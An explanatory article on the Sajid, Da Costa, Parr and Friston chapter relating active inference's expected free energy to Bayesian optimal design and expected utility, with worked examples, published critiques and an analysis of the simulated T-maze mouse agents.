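# Lancelot Da Costa and co-authors on active inference, Bayesian optimal design and expected utility

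## The chapter and the ideas it builds on

*Active Inference, Bayesian Optimal Design, and Expected Utility* (2022) is a book chapter by Noor Sajid, Lancelot Da Costa, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston. It concerns how an agent, meaning any person, animal or computer program that observes and acts, should divide its effort between learning about the world and getting what it wants. The chapter uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as parts of one process of probabilistic inference. In this theory, agents choose actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy. Sajid and her colleagues argue that two older rules for choosing actions are special cases of this one. If the agent has no preferences, minimizing expected free energy reduces to Bayesian optimal design, which selects the action expected to yield the most information. It reduces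 to maximizing expected utility, or choosing the action with the best results on average, when certain kinds of uncertainty are removed instead. If they are right, an agent that minimizes the whole quantity will both explore and pursue goals without a separate term for curiosity.

The problem arises whenever gathering information takes time or resources. Suppose a doctor can order a blood test or start treatment today. The test won't treat the illness, but without it the doctor may choose the wrong treatment. A doctor who chooses actions only for the information they provide has no reason ever to treat the patient. One who considers only results may or may not order the test, depending on how far ahead they look.

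Sajid and colleagues posted a 19-page preprint on September 21, 2021, and Cambridge University Press published the chapter online on May 19, 2022. It is chapter 6 of *The Drive for Knowledge*, edited by Irene Cogliati Dezza of University College London, Eric Schulz of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and Charley Wu of the University of Tübingen. The editors placed it in the part of the book on how humans search for information, though it reports no human data and supports its claims with algebra and a simulated mouse in a maze.

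All four authors had ties to the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging at University College London. Friston, a neuroscientist, proposed the free-energy principle, the broad theory of living systems from which active inference derives. Da Costa, the second author, is a mathematician who has worked on the principle's formal side. In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Imperial College London, 2024), Da Costa recalls hearing of the principle from a friend at Cambridge and finding it exciting without understanding it. During a later master's degree in brain science, Da Costa concluded that it was "a physicist's intuition" that still needed rigorous foundations, and set out to supply them.

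The idea of deriving both Bayesian optimal design and expected utility from one objective predates the chapter. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues assumed that action minimizes the divergence between desired and attainable states, and derived expected utility and exploration bonuses from that assumption. The chapter sets the two special cases side by side and simulates an agent for each. In *Active Inference As A Model Of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and Zhao (2024) later went further and derived the same mixture of exploration and goal-seeking from physical assumptions about how biological agents interact with the world, though the chapter's argument does not need that result.

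### Lindley and the value of an experiment

To rank actions by what they teach, one first needs a number for uncertainty. Claude Shannon's entropy provides it. For a probability distribution p,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 90/10 gamble has 0.325, and a certain outcome has zero.

One also needs a number for how far beliefs have moved. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

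D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln (q(x) / p(x)).

Suppose the doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have an infection or not, and the test is right nine times in ten whether or not the patient is infected. A positive result raises the doctor's probability of infection from 50% to 90%. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

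In this case the divergence equals the drop in entropy, from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, but only because the doctor started from even odds. If a second, independent test comes back negative, the doctor returns from 90/10 to 50/50. Entropy rises by 0.368 nats, while the divergence is 0.511 nats. The doctor has learned something and become less sure, which is normal. Divergence is also not an ordinary distance, since it is larger going from 90/10 to 50/50 than from 50/50 to 90/10. Averaged over all the results the doctor thinks possible, however, the divergence and the drop in entropy are always equal.

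In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley took that average as the measure of the information an experiment provides:

expected information gain = H(prior beliefs) − average H(beliefs after the result).

The expected information gain depends on what the experimenter already believes. The test has an expected gain of 0.368 nats for the doctor at 50/50, but only 0.146 nats for a doctor already at 90/10. Lindley applied the measure to experimental design problems in which the aim was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." Sajid and colleagues use "Bayesian optimal design" to mean choosing the experiment with the highest expected gain.

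Lindley's restriction matters because his measure doesn't take the stakes into account. A test for a fatal infection and a test for a harmless blood type get the same score if the odds and error rates are the same. This is fine for pure inquiry, but it gives the doctor no reason to stop testing and treat.

### Expected utility

The modern theory of choosing by results starts with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They wanted to put numbers on desires, although a person can usually report only which of two things they prefer, so they used gambles. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk might choose between a cup of coffee for certain and a glass that a chance device will fill with either tea or milk. The probability of tea at which the person finds the two offers equally good is the value of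 coffee on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1. If that probability is 70 percent, coffee has a value of 0.7.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A small enough chance of something much better or much worse must not overturn a preference. It must make no difference whether a gamble plays out in one stage or two. The utility of a gamble is then the average of its results' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged how much the axioms assume, remarking that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is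 legitimate."

They also took probabilities as given, in the form of long-run frequencies. Savage (1972) dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and derived both personal probabilities and utilities from them.

Savage's best-known illustration is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage listed the consequences without numbers, so the utilities in parentheses below are invented to show how the calculation works.

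| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility at 5% risk of rot | Expected utility at 20% risk of rot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet (6) | No omelet, five eggs lost (0) | 5.70 | 4.80 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (5.5) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (4.5) | 5.45 | 5.30 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, good egg lost (4.5) | Five-egg omelet (5) | 4.53 | 4.60 |

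With these numbers, the saucer becomes the best choice once the risk of rot passes 10 percent. Savage's cook inspects the egg only because doing so can prevent a ruined breakfast, and that benefit is fully included in expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility can therefore choose to gather information before acting, although Sajid and colleagues describe the expected-utility agent in their simulation as purely exploitive.

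The saucer is worth washing because of an unstated second step, in which the cook tips the egg into the bowl if it is good and discards it if it is not. The act is therefore a conditional plan, one whose later actions depend on what the cook sees along the way. Savage held that a chain of decisions should count as a single choice of such a plan, with branches like "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast." But Savage conceded that nobody can carry the principle very far. Planning even a picnic or a game of chess with every contingency laid out beforehand is beyond human power, so anyone who builds an agent has to simplify somewhere.

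### The decision problem in the chapter

Sajid and colleagues give their agent a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. At each time step the world is in a latent state, which the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. The state produces an outcome that the agent observes. In an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the temperature of a heat source is the latent state and the sensation of warmth is the outcome. The agent then acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability, called the transition probability, that depends only on the current state and the action.

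The agent carries a generative model of all this, meaning a joint probability distribution over states and outcomes. For two time steps and a policy π it is

P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂ | π) = P(s₁) P(o₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, π) P(o₂ | s₂).

From left to right, the model gives where things probably start, what the agent would observe there, where the policy would probably lead, and what the agent would observe next. The model predicts the outcomes of a policy, and applying Bayes' rule to it gives the probable states behind an outcome.

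A policy in the chapter is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, which is narrower than Savage's plan. In the omelet example, the policy "saucer, then bowl" adds the egg to the other five even if it is rotten, and "saucer, then bin" throws it away even if it is good. Using the invented utilities at a 20 percent risk of rot, and taking off half a point for using the saucer, these policies have expected utilities of 4.3 and 4.1, while breaking the egg straight into the bowl has 4.8. A cook who compared only fixed sequences by their expected utility would therefore never use the saucer, although the conditional plan is worth 5.3. An active inference agent revises its beliefs after each observation and scores its remaining options again, so it can still bin a bad egg once it has looked. However, it decides whether to look by using the scores of fixed sequences.

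### Free energy, and preferences as probabilities

Active inference is the proposal that agents perceive by minimizing one quantity, variational free energy, and choose policies by minimizing a related one, expected free energy. Exact Bayesian inference is often too costly to compute, so the agent holds an approximate belief Q(s) about latent states and adjusts it to make the variational free energy F as small as possible:

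F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o).

The last term, −ln P(o), is the surprise of the observation under the model, and since the divergence cannot fall below zero, F can never be smaller than the surprise. After the doctor's first positive test, which had a probability of one half, the surprise is 0.693 nats. A doctor who stays at 50/50 has a free energy of 1.204. Moving to 90/10 brings it down to 0.693, the lowest value possible, because 90/10 is the exact Bayesian answer. (In practice an algorithm calculates F from the joint model, without knowing that answer beforehand.)

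The free-energy principle is the much broader claim that living systems in general behave as if they minimize free energy. A reader can doubt it and still assess the chapter, because whether expected free energy reduces to the two older rules is a question of algebra and doesn't depend on how brains work.

Expected utility theory represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, while active inference represents both as probabilities. An agent has prior preferences, a distribution that gives higher probability to the outcomes it wants, and the logarithm of that probability serves as a utility. Any finite list of utilities u(o) can be converted into such a distribution by taking exp(u(o)) for each outcome and dividing by the total. The tea drinker's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for tea, coffee and milk become probabilities of about 47, 35 and 17 percent. Taking logarithms gives back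 the original utilities, all shifted by the same constant, so the differences between them stay the same.

These percentages describe what the person prefers to be served, and the agent uses a separate distribution for the outcomes it predicts a policy will bring. Da Costa and colleagues describe the preferences as an optimism bias inside the generative model. The agent rates the sensations it prefers as more likely, and then favors policies that would make them happen. An outcome with a preference probability of zero would have a log probability of minus infinity, so no other benefit could make up for even the slightest risk of it. Modelers therefore normally give every outcome at least a little probability.

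In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by ten changes no choice. Multiplying the tea drinker's utilities by ten before converting them to probabilities raises the preference for tea from 47 percent to 95 and reduces the preference for milk almost to zero. The ranking of gambles by average log probability stays the same. But expected free energy combines log preferences with information gain, both measured in nats, so whoever specifies the preferences also decides how much the agent will give up to learn.

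## How expected free energy contains both rules

Variational free energy is calculated from an observation, and a policy that the agent has not yet carried out has produced none. Expected free energy is instead an average over the outcomes the policy might bring. For one future time step, Sajid and colleagues define it as

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)].

Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the latent state under policy π. E is the average over the predicted states and the outcomes those states would produce. The joint distribution P(o, s) contains the agent's prior preferences and does not depend on the policy. P(s) and P(o) therefore describe what the agent wants, not what it expects. The preferences and the predictions share the same link from states to outcomes, P(o | s).

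For a longer policy, the agent adds up G over the time steps to come. It then gives each policy a probability using the softmax rule,

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies it is considering. If there are two policies and their scores differ by one nat, the one with the lower score gets a probability of 73 percent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels. The agent draws a policy from this distribution and takes that policy's next action.

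Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is not a bound on surprise, as Da Costa points out in the thesis.

### Two ways to split the formula

The joint distribution P(o, s) can be factored in two ways, and each gives a different reading of G. Writing it as P(o | s) P(s) gives

G = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]
= D(Q(s | π) ‖ P(s)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The average entropy, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the agent knew the state.

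Writing the joint distribution as P(s | o) P(o) instead gives

G = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(s | o) − ln P(o)].

Information gain also depends on Q(s | o, π), the agent's belief about the state once it has followed the policy and seen the outcome. That term isn't in the formula, but one can add it and subtract it again:

G = −E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o)] + E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(s | o)]
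= −(information gain) − (expected log preference) + (gap).

The gap is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. Leaving it out turns the equation into the inequality in the chapter:

G ≥ −(information gain) − (expected log preference).

The gap is zero when its two distributions, Q(s | o, π) and P(s | o), agree. Q(s | o, π) is the agent's belief about the state after seeing an outcome if it starts from the states it predicted, and P(s | o) is its belief if it starts from the states it prefers. The two agree if every outcome identifies the state with certainty, because the starting point then makes no difference. They also agree if the policy is predicted to bring about exactly the preferred distribution of states. More generally, the predicted and preferred odds must match among any states that could produce the same outcome.

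The right-hand side of the inequality can also be written as a risk plus an ambiguity. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives the steps. By Bayes' rule, Q(s | π) / Q(s | o, π) equals Q(o | π) / P(o | s), and substituting this gives

−(information gain) − (expected log preference) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

The ambiguity is the same as before, but the risk now compares outcomes instead of states. The state-based score equals G as defined, and the outcome-based score is never higher than G.

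The difference can change a decision. Suppose a doctor must choose between a treatment that is certain to make the patient well and one that works 55 percent of the time. A follow-up test is correct 90 percent of the time. The doctor's preferences assign a probability of 80 percent to the patient being well and 20 percent to the patient being ill, which implies a probability of 74 percent for a negative test. The scores, in nats, are as follows.

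| | Certain recovery | 55% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0.223 | 0.159 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| State-based score | 0.548 | 0.484 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.365 |
| Expected log preference | −0.406 | −0.782 |
| Outcome-based score | 0.406 | 0.417 |

Lower scores are better, so the outcome-based score favors the certain cure and the state-based score favors the unreliable one. The second result follows from the definition of risk, though it looks perverse. Risk is low when the distribution a policy is expected to produce is close to the preferred one, and a 100% chance of being well is further from the preferred 80/20 split than a 55/45 chance is.

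Papers on active inference often treat the two scores as one quantity. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives the same inequality and notes that the outcome-based score is the field's standard definition of expected free energy. The usual justification for equating the scores replaces P(s | o) with Q(s | o, π), which removes the gap between them by assumption. Kenny finds that this justification also assumes that outcomes leave beliefs about the state unchanged. Together, the two assumptions would make the information gain zero. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) instead treats the choice of which factor the preferences replace as a convention.

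### Removing the preferences

Sajid and colleagues recover Bayesian optimal design by setting the expected log preference to zero in the outcome-based score. This leaves only the negative of the information gain, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected gain. The expected gain is Lindley's measure, with the policy in place of the experiment and the latent state in place of the unknown quantity.

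The reduction only needs the expected log preference to be the same for every policy. It can't be zero when two or more outcomes are possible, because each would need a preference probability of one. But if the agent is indifferent among n outcomes, each has a preference probability of 1/n, and the expected log preference is −ln n whatever the policy. With the seven outcomes in the chapter's maze, this adds 1.946 nats to every score, so the ranking of policies and their softmax probabilities stay the same.

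The same argument fails for the state-based score. Indifference among n states gives

G = ln n − H(Q(s | π)) + E[H(P(o | s))],

which rewards policies that make the future state hard to predict, provided the outcomes are unambiguous. Consider an agent that can walk into a particular dark room or let a coin flip pick one of two identical dark rooms, without seeing how the coin lands. It will observe darkness either way, so neither policy has any information gain. Yet the state-based score is 0.693 for the chosen room and zero for the random one. An agent with this score prefers to get lost, although it learns nothing by doing so. Sajid and colleagues write in their conclusion that active inference reduces to optimal design when "no preferred state has been specified." That is true if outcomes reveal the state, but not in general.

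### Removing the value of information

The chapter recovers expected utility in two ways. The simpler way is to remove the information gain from the outcome-based score, which leaves −E[ln P(o)]. If log preferences are taken as utilities, minimizing this quantity maximizes expected utility over outcomes.

The other route starts from the state-based score and separates the preferences from everything else:

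G = −E[ln P(s)] + {E[H(P(o | s))] − H(Q(s | π))}.

Sajid and colleagues set the part in braces (the ambiguity minus the entropy of the predicted states) to zero. The agent then maximizes E[ln P(s)], its expected utility over states. If they removed only the ambiguity, the agent would still try to match a preferred distribution instead of maximizing expected utility, like the doctor who chose the unreliable treatment.

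Da Costa and co-authors call the two results equivalent and expect comparable behavior from them. This holds when each outcome corresponds to one state, but it can fail when several states produce the same outcome. Suppose a doctor's preferences assign a probability of 50 percent to a cured patient, 40 percent to a recovering patient who still has symptoms, and 10 percent to a patient who has a hidden disease and feels fine. Only symptoms are observable, so the preferred probability is 60 percent for no symptoms (50 plus 10) and 40 percent for symptoms. If the choice is between a treatment that leaves the disease hidden and one that leads to recovery with symptoms, expected utility over states favors the recovery. Expected utility over outcomes favors leaving the disease hidden, because the patient will have no symptoms.

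### What counts as a special case

The chapter sums up the two reductions as "Active inference = Bayes decision theory + optimal Bayesian design." But both work by deleting part of a formula, and any sum can be reduced to one of its terms this way. If we added a penalty for the doctor's working hours to the score and deleted everything else, the new theory would, by the same reasoning, contain a rule to minimize working hours. A formula can also combine information and preferences without a free-energy derivation. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes a method for adaptive experiments that weighs expected information gain directly against an expected log preference. The experimenter can use the preference to avoid slow tasks or to favor treatments that seem to be working.

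In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) construct what they regard as the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations. Like expected free energy, it contains an information gain term, but with the opposite sign, so an agent that minimized it would be penalized for expecting to learn. Deleting terms from expected free energy therefore shows what the formula contains, but not why an agent should use it.

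A stronger kind of special case keeps the whole formula but changes the environment so that one of the terms is the same for every policy. A doctor choosing among equally cheap and harmless tests only needs to compare the information they provide. If the agent knows exactly which state each policy will lead to, every policy has an information gain of zero and only the preferences matter. The agent must know this in advance, because even if it will see the resulting state perfectly, a policy equally likely to lead to either of two states has an expected information gain of 0.693 nats. That policy would beat one with a certain result and the same expected log preference.

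It is also possible to leave both the formula and the environment alone and strengthen the preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, start with a reward R(s) for each state and define the preferences as

P(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets how strongly the agent cares about reward. If the agent can observe the state, there is no ambiguity, and

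G = −β E[R(s)] + ln Z − H(Q(s | π)).

The term ln Z is the same for every policy. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible states, or of state sequences in a longer problem, while differences in expected reward are multiplied by β and so outweigh everything else as β goes to infinity. Da Costa and colleagues' Lemma 14 states that, in this limit, any action sequence that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences are equally rewarding, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy of future states, which keeps its options open. When states are only partly observable, the result still holds if the agent's inferences are exact, but the tie-break becomes the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity. The lemma compares fixed sequences of actions, so it does not cover conditional plans.

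In the treatment example, suppose the reward is 1 for a well patient and 0 for an ill one. The 80/20 preferences then correspond to a β of 1.39. Once β passes 1.53, an 82 percent preference for a well patient, the state-based score also favors the certain cure. For any finite set of policies, a large enough finite β makes the agent choose one with the highest expected reward.

Sajid and colleagues cite this work for the claim that active inference reduces to expected utility theory when the preferences are a point mass, with all the probability on one state. Taken literally, this would make scores infinite, because every other state would have a preference probability of zero. An agent with no perfectly safe option could not rank its policies or tell a near miss from a disaster. The lemma avoids both problems because it describes the agent's choices as β grows, and at every finite β the preferences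 still reflect the whole scale of rewards.

### The four formulations

The most detailed objection to treating these expressions as interchangeable comes from Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, published in the journal *Neural Computation*. They compare four formulations found in the literature:

- risk over states plus ambiguity
- risk over outcomes plus ambiguity
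- information gain and expected log preference
- the entropy of predicted states and an "expected energy," which is the average of ln P(o, s)

The state-based score can be written in the first or last of these ways, and the outcome-based score in the second or third. Champion and colleagues ask whether all four can follow from a single definition.

Their main objection concerns preferences. The proofs that connect the formulations assume that preferences over states and preferences over outcomes share the model's link between the two. In that case the preferred probability of an outcome has to be

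P(o) = Σ P(o | s) P(s).

Suppose there are two states and two outcomes, and the outcome matches the state 90 percent of the time. If p is the preferred probability of the first state, the preferred probability of the first outcome is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because p must lie between zero and one. A preferred probability of 0.95 for the first outcome would require p to be 1.0625, which is impossible. The range is narrower when the outcomes are noisier. In Champion and colleagues' example, the outcome matches the state only 60 percent of the time, and a preference of 0.8 for one outcome would require the preferred probabilities of the states to be 2 and −1.

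The preferences in the chapter's own simulation fall outside the permitted range. The maze has cheese in one of two arms, and a mouse that enters the correct arm has a 98 percent chance of getting it. With a shared link, the preferred probability of finding cheese in an arm could be at most 49 times that of finding none. Sajid and colleagues give the two outcomes log preferences of 6 and −6, a ratio of e¹², or about 163,000, which no preferences over states could produce.

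This doesn't make the simulation incoherent. Champion and colleagues accept that an agent can plan well with preferences over either outcomes or states, as long as the score matches that choice. Problems arise when a modeler switches between the two or wants both at once. They also exempt models in which each outcome corresponds to exactly one state, since these allow any preferences over outcomes. The abstract of their 2024 preprint did not mention this exception.

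Champion and colleagues add that both definitions have shortcomings. The state-based score has a published justification, but it assumes that an agent will reach its preferred distribution of states. The outcome-based score has no comparable derivation, but they think all four formulations can be recovered from it, two as equalities and two as upper bounds. They reason that minimizing an upper bound also minimizes the quantity below it. The treatment example shows that this doesn't always hold, because minimizing the state-based score selects the 55 percent treatment, which has the higher outcome-based score of the two. They leave open, as an empirical question, whether the choice of score affects behavior, though in principle it can.

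The chapter's authors do not appear to have published a separate reply. At a reviewer's suggestion, Champion and colleagues discuss an earlier defense of the unified view, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022). That paper uses physics to study systems with almost no random fluctuations, where hardly any information is lost between states and outcomes. The two kinds of risk therefore coincide, and all four formulations agree. The ambiguity is also close to zero, but Friston and colleagues keep it in applications so that a simulated agent will seek out unambiguous situations. Champion and colleagues accept the result for such systems, but it does not cover the noisy observations that a partially observable Markov decision process allows, such as a test that is wrong one time in ten.

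## Three simulated agents in a maze

To compare the full formula with its two special cases, Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse looking for cheese in a T-shaped maze. The mouse starts at the center. The cheese is in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm reveals which. The mouse gets two moves per trial, and it can't leave the left or right arm after entering it. So the best plan is to read the cue first and then go to the cheese.

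The mouse's generative model has eight latent states, one for each combination of its location (center or one of three arms) and the position of the cheese. It has seven outcomes: one at the center, which carries no information about where the cheese is, and two in each arm. The cue is always right. The mouse finds cheese 98 percent of the time in the correct arm and 2 percent of the time in the wrong one. Its log preferences are 6 for finding cheese, −6 for finding none and zero for everything else. It has ten policies. In four it starts by staying at the center, in four it starts with the cue, and in the other two it goes straight into the left or right arm and stays there.

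Each agent ran 50 trials. The cheese was in the right arm on trials 10 to 12 and on trial 30, and in the left arm on the other 46. The agents could not learn from one trial to the next, so they started every trial believing that the two arms were equally likely. Sajid and colleagues also kept a score, which did not affect the agents' choices. An agent got 5 points for reaching the cheese after reading the cue, 10 for going straight to it, and −10 for choosing the wrong arm. An agent that read the cue every time would have scored 250 points, and one that could learn the pattern and always went left would have scored 420.

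### What the agents did

The agent that minimized expected free energy went to the cue on every trial and then to the cheese. The agent that maximized information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the center, and scored poorly.

The agent that maximized expected utility was less consistent. On its first move, it was equally likely to stay at the center or visit the cue. After visiting the cue it went to the cheese, but after staying it could enter any of the three arms. On the first trial it stayed and then entered the right arm, which was the wrong one. According to the chapter, it collected a reward there, which happens only 2 percent of the time in the model. None of the three agents ever went straight into the left or right arm.

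Sajid and colleagues explain that the utility agent "does not care about the information inferred," so it is indifferent between the cue and the center. They conclude that such agents behave suboptimally because they do not seek informative cues.

### Calculating the choices

The chapter does not list the policies' values, but its settings are enough to calculate them. The figures in the rest of this section come from these calculations unless a source is named.

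Before the first move, every policy has an expected utility of zero, because an arm is as likely to be wrong as right, so the policies differ only in the information they provide. Visiting the cue provides 0.693 nats of information. Entering an arm provides 0.595, slightly less because finding cheese does not prove that the arm is the correct one. The standard scheme adds up the gains from both moves without updating beliefs in between, so going to the cue and staying there counts the same 0.693 nats twice, for a total of 1.386. The total is 1.288 for going to the cue and then to an arm, and 1.190 for entering an arm and staying there.

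The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities. The free-energy agent's probabilities, summed over policies with the same first move, are about 0.50 for going to the cue, 0.25 for staying at the center and 0.12 for each of the other arms. Its highest-rated policy is to go to the cue and stay there. The value of the correct arm becomes 5.76 (0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6) only after the agent reads the cue, and it then chooses that arm with a probability of 99 percent.

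According to the chapter, the agent draws a policy at random from its distribution. If so, the free-energy agent should have visited the cue on only about half the trials, yet it went every time. It would do this if it always took the most probable next move. Da Costa and colleagues describe the standard scheme that way in their paper on reward maximization. The same rule would explain why the utility agent never went straight into an arm. Its ten policies all tie at zero, but four begin by staying, four begin with the cue, and only one begins with each of the other two arms. Staying and the cue therefore have a probability of 40 percent each, and the two arms have 10 percent each.

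The information agent's behavior is harder to explain. Its first move has the same probabilities as the free-energy agent's, since every expected utility is zero. After it reads the cue, it has nothing left to learn, so all four possible moves have an information gain of zero. It should then enter the left or right arm about half the time, but the chapter's agent avoided both.

### Why the utility agent ignored the cue

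The policies "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each have an expected utility of zero because the cheese may be on the other side. The sensible plan, "read the cue, then go where it points," has an expected utility of 5.76, but it is not among the ten policies because its second move depends on what the mouse sees. An agent that maximized expected utility over conditional plans, as Savage's theory requires, would go to the cue on every trial even without curiosity.

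*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) raises this objection to the chapter's simulation. Kuhn uses rewards of 1 and −1, so gambling on an arm is worth 0 on average and reading the cue first is worth 1. Kuhn also considers a version in which the mouse can leave a wrong arm and collect a reward on both moves. Gambling then brings 2 or 0 with equal probability, and reading the cue brings 1 for certain. An agent that cares only about the average is indifferent, but one with diminishing returns to reward prefers the cue. In both versions, an expected-utility agent can have good reason to seek information.

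Three of the chapter's authors had described the same game earlier in *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020). That paper calls the game "engineered to confound" agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This is true of fixed sequences, but decision theory does not limit an agent to those. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for measuring agency in AI systems, uses a similar maze and restricts its agent to planning one step ahead so that it "cannot simply look two steps ahead." The agent can then value the cue only for the information itself.

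Planning with fixed sequences is called open-loop planning. Nuijten and de Vries distinguish it from failing to replan after real observations in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026). The chapter's utility agent does replan, so it goes to the cheese whenever it happens to have visited the cue. But like the cook who compared only fixed sequences, it can't take that later reaction into account when deciding whether to visit the cue.

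### The value of information

Decision theory has its own measure of what an observation is worth. In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to have their uncertainty resolved. For an observation o and actions a, it is

value of information = E[max E(u | a, o)] − max E(u | a),

where u is utility and each maximum is over actions. The first term is the average result of choosing after the observation, and the second is the result of choosing without it. For the cue, the value is 5.76 − 0 = 5.76.

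Unlike information gain, this measure depends on the stakes. If the mouse's preferences were 0.6 and −0.6 instead of 6 and −6, the cue would be worth only 0.576, though it would still provide 0.693 nats.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses Howard's idea to explain what the information term in expected free energy does. It compares three agents that all update their beliefs as they go. The first plans conditionally and earns the most reward possible. The second plans open-loop and considers only reward. The third also plans open-loop but adds information gain to the reward, as standard active inference does. The second agent undervalues observations because it ignores how they will improve its later choices. Wei argues that the information term partly makes up for this.

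Wei's main theorem puts upper limits on how far the two open-loop agents can fall short of the first. With some of the terms grouped together, the limits are

reward only: A + B × γR / (1 − γ)
reward plus information gain: A + B × (γR / (1 − γ) − 1).

R is the size of the largest reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reflects how much the open-loop planner undervalues the best agent's actions, and B is proportional to the average information gain per step. The information term lowers the limit by B, which can be a small improvement. For example, if γ is 0.9 and R is 6, the part of the limit that depends on information falls from 54B to 53B. A lower limit doesn't guarantee that the third agent will do better than the second in any particular problem.

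The theorem assumes that, on average, an observation improves the agent's prospects of reward by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. It also assumes that the best agent's actions look no worse to the third agent than to the second, and that every action the agents take has an expected information gain of at least 2 nats. Wei calls the last two assumptions conservative and says the 2-nat minimum is partly for mathematical convenience.

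The maze never meets the third condition. To gain 2 nats from an observation, an agent must start with at least eight possibilities, but the mouse has only two, so it can gain at most 0.693 nats. Wei remarks that in many problems the uncertainty soon disappears, and that the three kinds of agent then differ very little. In the maze, a single look at the cue removes all the uncertainty, yet the difference is still large. The chapter's utility agent reads the cue on about half its trials and averages a utility of 2.88 per trial, while the conditional plan averages 5.76.

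### Sophisticated inference

*Sophisticated Inference* had already set out a way to plan conditionally within active inference. Friston and colleagues have the agent imagine each outcome that an action might bring, work out what it would then believe, and evaluate its next action from there. If b is the agent's current belief and b′ is its belief after the imagined outcome, the value of action a is

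G(a, b) = (expected free energy of the next step) + E[G(a′, b′)],

where the average is over outcomes and the actions a′ that the agent would then be likely to take. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent ignores branches with a probability below 1/16.

They tested the method in a version of the T-maze with a 95 percent reliable cue, log preferences of 2 and −2, and 32 trials. The mouse could learn, and the reward was always on the left after the first couple of trials. A mouse that planned two steps ahead went confidently to the cue until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm. A mouse that looked only one step ahead behaved similarly but less confidently, and switched to the left arm on trial 10. A third mouse, which considered only expected utility and did not plan recursively, found the cue and the center equally attractive, as in the chapter.

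The difference became clearer when Friston and colleagues made the cue slightly unpleasant, lowering its utility by 1. The recursive mouse still visited the cue, but the one-step mouse stayed at the center and learned nothing. The chapter's free-energy agent would be affected similarly. If visiting the cue reduced utility by 1 nat, the probability that the agent moved there first would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, and staying at the center would become its most probable first move. Reading the cue and following it would still have an expected utility of 4.76.

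Neither the chapter nor *Sophisticated Inference* reports a T-maze agent that plans conditionally and considers only utility. The table adds that case for the chapter's maze. For conditional plans, it assumes the agent chooses its first move by the same softmax rule and then makes the best possible second move.

| Type of planning | What the agent values | Best plan that starts with the cue | Best other plan | Probability of visiting the cue first |
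|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | Utility | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Fixed sequences | Utility and information | 1.39 | 1.19 | 50% |
| Conditional plans | Utility | 5.76 | 0 | 99% |
| Conditional plans | Utility and information | 6.45 | 0.69 | 99% |

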